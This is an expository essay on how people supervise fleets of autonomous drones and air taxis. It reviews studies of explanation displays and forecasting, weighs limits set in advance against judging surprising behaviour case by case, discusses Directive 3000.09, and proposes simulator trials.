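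A NASA experiment shows how much self-ratings can miss. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting Operations* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), ten certified drone pilots supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. Each pilot did four sessions of about 15 minutes, two of them with a software assistant. The assistant gave the mission a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, the assistant also recommended a response. Pilots could type "why" to see the reasons.

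| | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 27.25 | 27.40 |
| Self-rated workload (NASA TLX) | 20.93 | 22.37 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.55 | 4.33 |
| Pilots who acted on a battery fault | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted when visibility dropped | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in workload, awareness, trust or objective performance with and without the assistant. But eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant had made no difference, a split that one-sided would happen less than 1% of the time. Most of the unassisted pilots did not notice the fault, yet average self-rated awareness was just as high without the assistant as with it.

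The display showed battery information in both conditions, so the assistant probably helped mainly by directing the pilots' attention to it. In the assisted sessions, all but one pilot followed the recommended responses. The experiment didn't include wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether pilots would have followed those too.

### Forecasting the next action

Neither the experiments on advice nor NASA's experiment asked people to predict what a particular aircraft would do next. The assistant in NASA's experiment warned of risks to the drones, so the results don't show whether a supervisor can foresee the drones' own choices.

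In one partial test described in the review, people watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers through a town. Their Level 2 and Level 3 awareness improved when the display also showed hazards, other constraints and uncertainty. Level 3 is projection, so this suggests that people could look further ahead. But the displays in this line of research projected things such as how the robot's supplies would change, and a person could forecast those correctly without knowing where the robot would go next. Other studies of squad robots found no effect on awareness.

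In a more direct test, described earlier, people predicted a simulated agent's next action more accurately after reading a good explanation. They had only that agent to think about, so the evidence suggests that explanations can improve predictions about one agent, but it doesn't show that a supervisor could use them to predict the behaviour of a fleet.

Designers also need to consider forecasting. Cleland-Huang and colleagues treat showing a machine's progress and showing its future intentions as separate requirements. A bar showing that drone 3 has searched 60% of its area meets the first requirement, but the supervisor can't tell from it when the drone will leave.

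### Several explanations at once

Every explanation takes time to read, and several aircraft may produce one at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with DroneResponse, the search-and-rescue system whose drones can switch from searching to tracking on their own. They analysed answers from 78 people recruited online, who each watched one of five recordings of simulated missions, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds. After a drone had explained its behaviour, the researchers stopped the recording and asked viewers to describe the situation.

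Everyone understood what was happening when a single drone correctly reported mist and flew lower and slower. People found it harder when two drones reported events at the same time. In that case, 64% of the online participants understood both events when a brief message appeared next to each drone on the map, compared with 48% when they saw detailed explanation boxes.

This gap is weak evidence against showing detail, because each recording had only about 16 online participants on average and the gap could easily be due to chance. The participants' behaviour is more informative. When two drones reported events, only about 20% of online participants said they had looked at the video from both. One experienced drone pilot complained of "too many events happening at the same time". In an earlier trial of the display, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check all the events that happened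 at once.

Supporters of transparency can reply that these problems call for shorter explanations. The brief messages paired an event with an action, such as mist with flying lower, and left out details of speed and altitude. When a drone needed someone to take over, a flashing icon was enough to alert six of the seven experienced participants. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average. That number comes from short recordings and may not hold for a supervisor who knows the aircraft well.

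Where the information appears may matter too. The review describes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed the automation's activities beside the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster and found the work less complex. In the third, the automation ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. Awareness did not improve, and operators detected fewer problems in the plant. The extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the automation was also different, so we can't be sure that the layout caused these results.

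Only two studies in the review found that transparency increased workload. This is reassuring for a supervisor with one or two aircraft, but many of the studies involved a single robot, car or wingman, so they provide little evidence about workload when twenty aircraft are showing their plans and reasons.

### Plans that change after the supervisor reads them

A displayed plan is useful only until the aircraft changes it. Even if designers keep the display continuously updated, the supervisor will still remember some outdated plans and expect the aircraft to follow them.

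Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read an aircraft's plan, and each aircraft changes its plan at random, once every 10 minutes on average. A supervisor who did nothing but read plans would get back to each of four aircraft once a minute. At any given moment, the average share of remembered plans that are out of date is

share = 1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x

where x is the time between readings divided by the average time between changes.

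| Aircraft | Time between readings | Remembered plans out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 minute | 5% |
| 20 | 5 minutes | 21% |
| 76 | 19 minutes | 55% |

These numbers are invented, and a delivery drone on a routine flight would probably change its plan far less often. A real supervisor would also have other work, so more time would pass between readings.

If all 76 plans are on the screen, the supervisor doesn't need to remember them, but still has to know when to look one up. In the taxi example, the supervisor was busy with a motor and had no reason to check a taxi that had been flying normally.

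A display can also make a plan look more settled than it is. If the taxi will go left or right depending on where the storm moves, a single line on the map would give the supervisor false confidence. The third level of Chen and colleagues' model covers this because it includes uncertainty. The display could show both routes and when the software expects to choose between them. If the taxi loses its radio link, the display should also show how old the last plan is.

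### Good reasons for bad plans

In one DroneResponse recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Five of the seven experienced participants believed a person was there. Online participants got 23% of the questions about the situation right, compared with 62.5% for the recording in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

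Their experiment can't show that the explanations misled people, because no group watched the recordings without them. People might have been just as wrong if they had only seen the drone start to follow something. Among the online participants who saw the false detection, 81% checked the drone's video or said they wanted to. But ten comments about that recording mentioned difficulty recognising objects in the video, so a poor picture, rather than a persuasive explanation, may have misled at least some of these people.

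The pooled experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues are better evidence for the objection because they compared fuller displays with basic ones. People agreed with the software more often when it showed its reasoning, but they caught no more of its mistakes, even though the evidence was on the screen. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a 2017 paper on two studies of displays based on the three-level model, found that trust also rose with transparency, but that adding information about uncertainty brought no further increase.

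More trust can be a good result if the software is usually right and people used to reject its good advice. The three studies in which people rejected more wrong proposals show that explanations can also help people catch errors. It isn't clear why explanations helped in those studies but not in the pooled experiments.

A reason may help most when the supervisor can easily compare it with other information. A message that the taxi is avoiding a storm is easy to check if the weather radar is on the same map. Without the radar, the supervisor can only believe the message or not. To make checking easier, DroneResponse includes the relevant video frames in its detailed explanation box. The supervisor doesn't have to search for the evidence, but the frames still have to be clear enough to show whether the object is a person.

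### Ways to show less

The simplest way to reduce reading is to show only changes of plan. With the same invented numbers, four aircraft would produce 6 seconds of reading per minute and 20 aircraft would produce 30 seconds. With 76 aircraft, there would be 114 seconds of reading per minute, so software would have to choose which changes to show. It could select those that affect another aircraft, such as a turn towards a pad where another taxi is landing. A display of changes also doesn't reveal an aircraft that should have changed its plan but hasn't, such as a taxi still heading for a closed pad.

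Timelines show what each aircraft has done and will do, which can help a supervisor prepare for drones 3 and 4 both leaving to recharge at 2:15. Cleland-Huang and colleagues also recommend keeping a history so that people can find out why a machine made an earlier decision. But a timeline only helps someone who is looking at it. The NASA pilots had one in every session, and most of them still missed the battery fault when they worked without the assistant. Timelines can also draw attention away from the present, as they did in the earlier experiments on interruptions and decision aids.

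Another option is to explain only on request. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by letting students choose whether to see the fuller display on each mission. They chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and about a fifth of all the students never chose it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often on missions they considered difficult. But they were no more accurate overall than when the researchers chose the display for them.

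Some of NASA's pilots wanted to see the reasons for the assistant's recommendations without having to type "why". A more basic problem is that supervisors can't ask about a change they haven't noticed, so a system that explains its plans on request must also signal when a plan has changed.

DroneResponse's designers tried having the software give a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. This saves reading, but it hides the details when a drone is confident and wrong. In one recording, a drone reported mist that wasn't there, with enough confidence that the software left out the detailed explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend considering the consequences of an action as well as its uncertainty. If a drone stops searching for a hiker to follow the wrong object, the hiker could die, so the decision is worth checking even when the drone is confident.

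Combining these approaches seems more promising than using any one alone. The map could always show each aircraft's planned path, add a brief reason when a change affects another aircraft, and show everything else only when the supervisor requests it. None of the experiments described here tested that combination.

### Measuring forecasts as the fleet grows

In an experiment on forecasting, supervisors would oversee fleets of 4, 12 and 36 simulated drones using three kinds of display. The first would show only the drones' positions, the second would add their planned paths, and the third would also give the reasons for those paths. The researchers would ask about randomly chosen drones, as in the proposed test of whether supervisors must follow each aircraft, but only about what each drone will do in the next two minutes. Supervisors would give a probability for each possible action.

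If drones change course in only 5% of two-minute periods and the questions come at random times, someone who always answers "it will carry on" will be right 95% of the time. The researchers should therefore ask about half the questions just before a change. They should also make some drones abandon their displayed plans, to see whether supervisors allow for that possibility.

Supervisors should answer some test questions with the display visible and others with it hidden. Questions with the display visible measure whether they can find the right plan and read it in time, while those with it hidden measure what they already knew, which matters when there is no time to look.

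If displayed plans restore supervisors' ability to predict what the drones will do, forecasts should stay accurate as the fleet grows from 4 drones to 36. If attention is the limit, the plans should help a lot with 4 drones but much less with 36. The supervisors would also do their ordinary work, including responding to an occasional fault, because better forecasts would not justify a display that makes people miss a failing motor.

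This experiment would need fewer people than the tests of surprise failures because each supervisor can make many forecasts. If displayed plans raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, and this gain had a standard deviation of 15 points across supervisors, about 20 supervisors would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting a 10-point drop in the gain between the smallest and largest fleets would take about 40 supervisors.

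A final session without the plans and reasons could test whether reasons teach supervisors anything lasting. Supervisors who had learned that headwinds send drones home early should still expect drone 4 to head home soon after drone 3, while those who had only read the planned paths would have to guess.

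## Whether surprising behaviour should be prevented or judged case by case

Even with a good display, some of an aircraft's plans will surprise its supervisor. The air taxi's left turn round the storm was surprising, but it was a good decision. A faulty weather sensor could have caused the same turn, and it would have looked the same on the map.

Some designers would limit in advance what the aircraft can do. Others would let aircraft find unexpected solutions and train supervisors to tell the good ones from faults. Limits suit civil aviation, where preventing fatal collisions matters more than the few minutes a shorter route would usually save. The case for accepting surprises is stronger in combat, where an enemy can exploit predictable aircraft.

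### Limits set in advance

Designers can limit an aircraft's behaviour in several ways, and each can go wrong. The rules in this table are invented.

| Limit | Rule for an air taxi | When the rule causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Stay inside a corridor 2 km wide | A storm fills the corridor |
| Pre-approved response | If the radio link fails, land at the nearest pad | The nearest pad has just closed |
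| Approval of new plans | Ask the supervisor before leaving the planned route | The supervisor is busy with another taxi |
| Blocking software | Reject any command that would bring the taxi within 500 metres of another aircraft | The only way out of a worse danger passes within 450 metres |

Blocking software is a simple program that sits between the route planner and the flight controls. Before a command takes effect, the program works out where the command would take the aircraft over the next several seconds. If the aircraft would break a rule, the program replaces the command with a safe one, such as levelling off. The planner can be very complicated, because developers can concentrate on proving that the blocking program works. But if a sensor gives the wrong position for another aircraft, the program will keep its own aircraft away from the wrong area.

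Limits on what an aircraft may do work whether or not anyone is watching, and a supervisor of 76 drones has no more rules to learn than a supervisor of four. Limits also make faults easier to recognise. If an air taxi leaves its corridor only when it has a fault, a supervisor who sees one leave knows it is faulty and can act without working out why it turned.

Limits can conflict in situations the designers didn't foresee. If a storm pushes a taxi towards the edge of its corridor while another aircraft blocks the way ahead, the taxi may be unable to stay inside the boundary and also follow the 500-metre rule. The designers then need another rule for which limit takes priority, and the supervisor has more to remember as they add exceptions. Limits can also cause surprises. If the planner keeps commanding a turn and the blocking software keeps cancelling it, the supervisor will see the taxi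 weaving for no obvious reason.

Supporters of limits can reply that rules should restrict outcomes rather than routes, which keeps most of the useful options. But these wide limits prevent harm and still allow the aircraft to surprise their supervisor. Limits narrow enough to prevent surprise would also rule out some good decisions.

### A test pilot's case for judging surprises

Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a YFQ-42A, the test version of General Atomics' Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, he recalls that one keystroke turned him from a pilot into "something like a dog handler" (Search, 2026).

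On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the autonomy software had to hold an altitude and airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. Search says this would have been easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made what he calls an "inappropriate turn", so he ordered it onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. This reduced the chance of another unexpected turn that might cause a mid-air collision.

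Search explains that aircrews have traditionally treated a surprise as a malfunction to fix, or fallen back on a ranked set of limits. When a traditional aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of pre-approved actions, so the pilot knows what it will do. Software that doesn't follow a script can do something "both correct and unexpected". Search worries that operators under stress will reject anything they don't understand, and so lose the improvisation the Air Force is paying for. He argues that if the Air Force won't let these aircraft improvise, it should buy more remotely controlled drones or missiles instead.

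This is one officer's personal view, and the flight episode concerns one aircraft. Search gives no figures for how often the software surprised the team or how often it was right. The only surprise he describes from a real flight was a bad decision, and he handled it with a response the team had prepared in advance. The episode therefore supports limits at least as well as it supports judging each case. His example of a potentially useful surprise, a patrol aircraft that cuts a corner, is hypothetical.

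Other accounts of flights add little. *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026) relays a report by Collins Aerospace, which makes the autonomy software, about a four-hour mission with one operator on the ground. The article mentions no unexpected behaviour, good or bad.

#### The proposed manual

Search wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for people who supervise autonomous aircraft. It would cover the job of supervising across all aircraft types, as existing Air Force manuals do for flight testing and medical evacuation. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Search has reviewed them and says operators still have no guidance on judging whether an aircraft that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

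The manual would rate risk by how hard a task is for the software, which may differ from how hard it is for a person. For example, software trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting them in an area of another shape, though a pilot would probably expect the opposite.

Search would express these risks as probabilities. Simulators could show how reliably the software performs each task, but operators would have to consider whether the sensor data in a real mission is as good as the training data. They would also have to allow for software updates, because a new bug can cause an error however much training the aircraft has had.

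The manual would also take into account the operator's available attention. Search says an operator could fly one drone at a time when landing it with a joystick, but could potentially manage hundreds patrolling fixed areas. A pilot racing to intercept an enemy fighter might be able to send a command only once every five minutes. The manual would therefore rate a task as harder if it needed commands more often than the operator could give them.

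### The time it takes to judge

The main objection to judging surprises case by case is that a supervisor of several aircraft may not have time. Two jets 10 km apart, each flying towards the other at 250 metres a second, will meet in 20 seconds. The pilots in NASA's Reaper simulation needed about half a minute to reach the second of two simultaneous conflicts, and they didn't have to work out whether the drone's software was broken.

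Search's manual partly addresses this by including attention in the risk rating. But if a pilot can send only one command every five minutes, a high rating is useful mainly as a reason not to give the aircraft that task, so in practice it works as a limit set in advance.

Search also hopes that training will make the right decisions instinctive, although he says mathematics may be more useful than intuition. Crews could use both by working out the probabilities before take-off and then practising a few simple responses.

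The best response depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that a surprise is a fault, H the harm if the supervisor lets a fault continue, and B the benefit lost if the supervisor overrides a good decision. If overriding is itself safe, it is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + H).

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the supervisor should override when the chance of a fault is above 10%. For an air taxi, the harm might be 999 times the benefit, since a fault could kill the passengers while a good detour might save only a few minutes. The threshold would then be 0.1%. These ratios are invented, but they show why the same surprise might need a different response in a different aircraft. Search points out that an autonomous wingman could save a pilot's life by distracting an opponent, or could collide with a friendly aircraft. With so much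 to gain, a fighter pilot might reasonably accept a higher risk of a fault.

But overriding isn't always safe. If the supervisor orders the taxi back onto its old route, it will fly into the storm. The supervisor needs a safer default, such as the heading Search's team had planned. An aircraft can fly a heading like that while the supervisor works out what happened, if the sky ahead is clear and the aircraft has enough fuel or battery.

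Even a skilled supervisor will override many good decisions if faults are rare. If 10 out of 100 surprises are faults and the other 90 are good decisions, a supervisor who judges 90% of each correctly will stop nine faults but also override nine good decisions. Half of the overrides will be mistakes, and a supervisor who learns this may hesitate the next time.

Supporters of Search's approach can reply that people may need to judge each kind of surprise only once. Search argues that common guidance would help operators diagnose odd behaviour and pass updates across the fleet. For example, once every crew knows that patrol aircraft cut corners, they will no longer be surprised when one does.

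Judging surprising behaviour case by case requires someone to collect the cases. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and those from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools for surveillance and target identification, so the answers may not apply to Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

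### Planning routes that people expect

An aircraft could also avoid unnecessary surprises by accounting for the supervisor's expectations when it plans. The idea comes from research on robots that work near people. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion allows someone who doesn't know the goal to work it out.

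Their experiments supported the prediction that predictability and legibility can conflict. For example, suppose an air taxi is heading for the left of two neighbouring landing pads. The predictable path is straight towards that pad, but a legible path might swing further left at the start so that anyone watching could tell which pad the taxi had chosen.

Dragan and colleagues modelled people's expectations by assuming that they expect a robot to act efficiently, which means keeping some cost, such as distance, low. An aircraft's route planner could use a simpler formula based on the same idea. It would give each possible route a score and choose the lowest:

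score = task cost + w × departure

The task cost measures the route's distance, time or danger. The departure is how far the route strays from the one the supervisor expects. The weight, w, sets how much predictability counts in choosing the route.

#### A patrol that cuts a corner

In Search's example, an aircraft is patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route, but to cover more ground, the software might cut the corner instead of flying along the boundary.

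Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route along the new boundary is 40 km long. The shortcut is 28 km long and strays up to 5 km from the boundary route, which is the one the supervisor expects. If the task cost is the distance in kilometres, the scores are:

| Weight | Boundary route | Shortcut | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 28 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 40 | 43 | Boundary route |

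The choice changes when the weight reaches 12 / 5, or 2.4. At a weight of 3, the aircraft gives up a 12 km saving to do what the supervisor expects.

If an enemy missile site near the boundary adds danger equivalent to 20 km of extra flying, the boundary route's score rises to 60, and the aircraft takes the shortcut even at a weight of 3. The weight therefore prevents a surprise with a small benefit but allows one with a large benefit. A rule against straying more than 2 km from the expected route would prevent both.

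Designers could apply Search's point about attention by having the software raise the weight when the supervisor is busy. But if they raised it too far, for example to 7, the shortcut would score 63 and the aircraft would fly past the missile site to avoid surprising the supervisor.

The planner also needs an accurate estimate of what the supervisor expects. A supervisor who hasn't heard about the closed corner expects the aircraft to fly into it. Both permitted routes will surprise this supervisor, and the planner will have measured their departure from a route the supervisor didn't expect. A message about the closure might help more than any choice of weight.

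The weight doesn't guarantee safety either, because a route that passes close to another aircraft could still get the best score if it is short and familiar. Designers would probably keep a few firm limits, such as a minimum distance from other traffic, and use the weight to choose among the routes within those limits.

#### Evidence from robots

Experiments with robots support limiting how far motion can stray from what people expect. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had robots exaggerate their movements to make their goals clearer, but capped how surprising the motion could be. In studies with novice users, the exaggeration made the robots' goals significantly clearer as long as the motion stayed within the cap. Beyond it, the motion became confusing, and users were significantly less confident about what the robot intended.

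Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) tested predictable and legible motion on a physical task that people and robots did together. The results suggested that such motion improved performance, made the work more fluent and increased people's trust or comfort.

This is encouraging, but someone working beside a robot can watch it much more closely than a supervisor can watch four taxis on a map. Dragan and Srinivasa also said that generating such motion in complex situations remains a challenge, and this matters for aircraft. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a planner of this kind helps someone supervise several aircraft.

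### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version, which appears to be the latest public text, requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. An earlier version used stronger wording, under which these measures "will ensure" that the systems do so.

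The directive does not define "as anticipated". If it means that the operator must expect each action, an action that was correct but surprising would violate the policy. If it means that the system must behave within a range that its developers and testers have foreseen, the policy would allow an aircraft to cut a corner when its operator did not expect it to. The rest of the text fits the second, broader meaning better. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the definition of failure depends on whether a system performs as intended or designed, rather than on whether it surprised anyone.

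The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from the operator. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, reviewers must verify that tests have shown people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The system's controls and displays must also be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The displays must give clear feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must train operators and commanders in how the autonomy works, what it can do and where its limits are, and must review that training periodically.

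A pilot could meet all these requirements and still not know what to do when a wingman suddenly turns left. Search thinks amending the directive would be the wrong fix, because rules for parts of a system would be too detailed for such a document. He also considers a general instruction to expect the unexpected too vague to be useful.

Search says that Collaborative Combat Aircraft technically fall within the directive's scope. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and does not apply to civil air taxis or delivery drones. Even for armed aircraft, most of its detailed requirements concern attacks, not ordinary manoeuvres such as the turn that Search overrode.

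The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule.

The deadline was therefore 3 September, but the Pentagon was still working on the update after United Nations talks on autonomous weapons early that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. At those talks, US and Russian negotiators succeeded in removing from the draft international rules a requirement that such weapons operate predictably and safely. This doesn't change US policy, but it leaves the draft without a general standard of predictability.

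### Trials with good and faulty surprises

No published trial appears to have tested how well supervisors can tell whether an aircraft's surprising behaviour is justified or caused by a fault. Researchers could test this in a simulator with matched pairs of events. In one session, an air taxi would turn left to avoid a real storm. In another, it would make the same turn because of a sensor fault, which the supervisor could discover by comparing the aircraft's reported reason with the weather radar.

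For each surprise, supervisors would choose to let the aircraft continue, override it, or send it to a safe holding position while they investigated. The researchers would record how long the choice took and whether it was right. A correct override that came too late to prevent a collision would count as a failure.

The score also has to separate skill from caution. Someone who overrides every surprise will stop every fault without being able to tell faults from good decisions. Psychologists use a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") for this:

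d′ = z(share of faults overridden) − z(share of good surprises overridden)

Here, z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The score is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56, for a supervisor who overrides 90% of faults and 10% of good surprises, and 0 for one who overrides 90% of both. Holding the aircraft in a safe place would need a separate score, because it may be a sensible first step whether the surprise is good or a fault.

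Faults should be rare in some of the trial's sessions and common in others, because people who expect half of all surprises to be faults will probably override more often. Many of the surprises should also be kinds that the supervisors' training didn't cover, since otherwise the trial would show only that people can memorise examples.

The researchers would randomly assign supervisors to one of four arrangements: aircraft with narrow limits, aircraft that give weight to predictability when planning, unrestricted aircraft with ordinary supervisor training, or unrestricted aircraft with supervisor training based on Search's manual. Each supervisor would handle one, four and twelve aircraft in separate sessions, in varying order. Because narrow limits might leave few surprises to judge, the researchers would compare the number of dangerous situations and the amount of useful work the aircraft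 completed, as well as d′.

If supervisors with the manual's training still judged surprises quickly and accurately while each supervising twelve aircraft, and the unrestricted aircraft did more useful work without more danger, that would be strong evidence for accepting surprises. If supervisors judged well with one aircraft but with four were too slow or little better than guessing, designers would have good reason to limit what each aircraft can do whenever one person supervises several.
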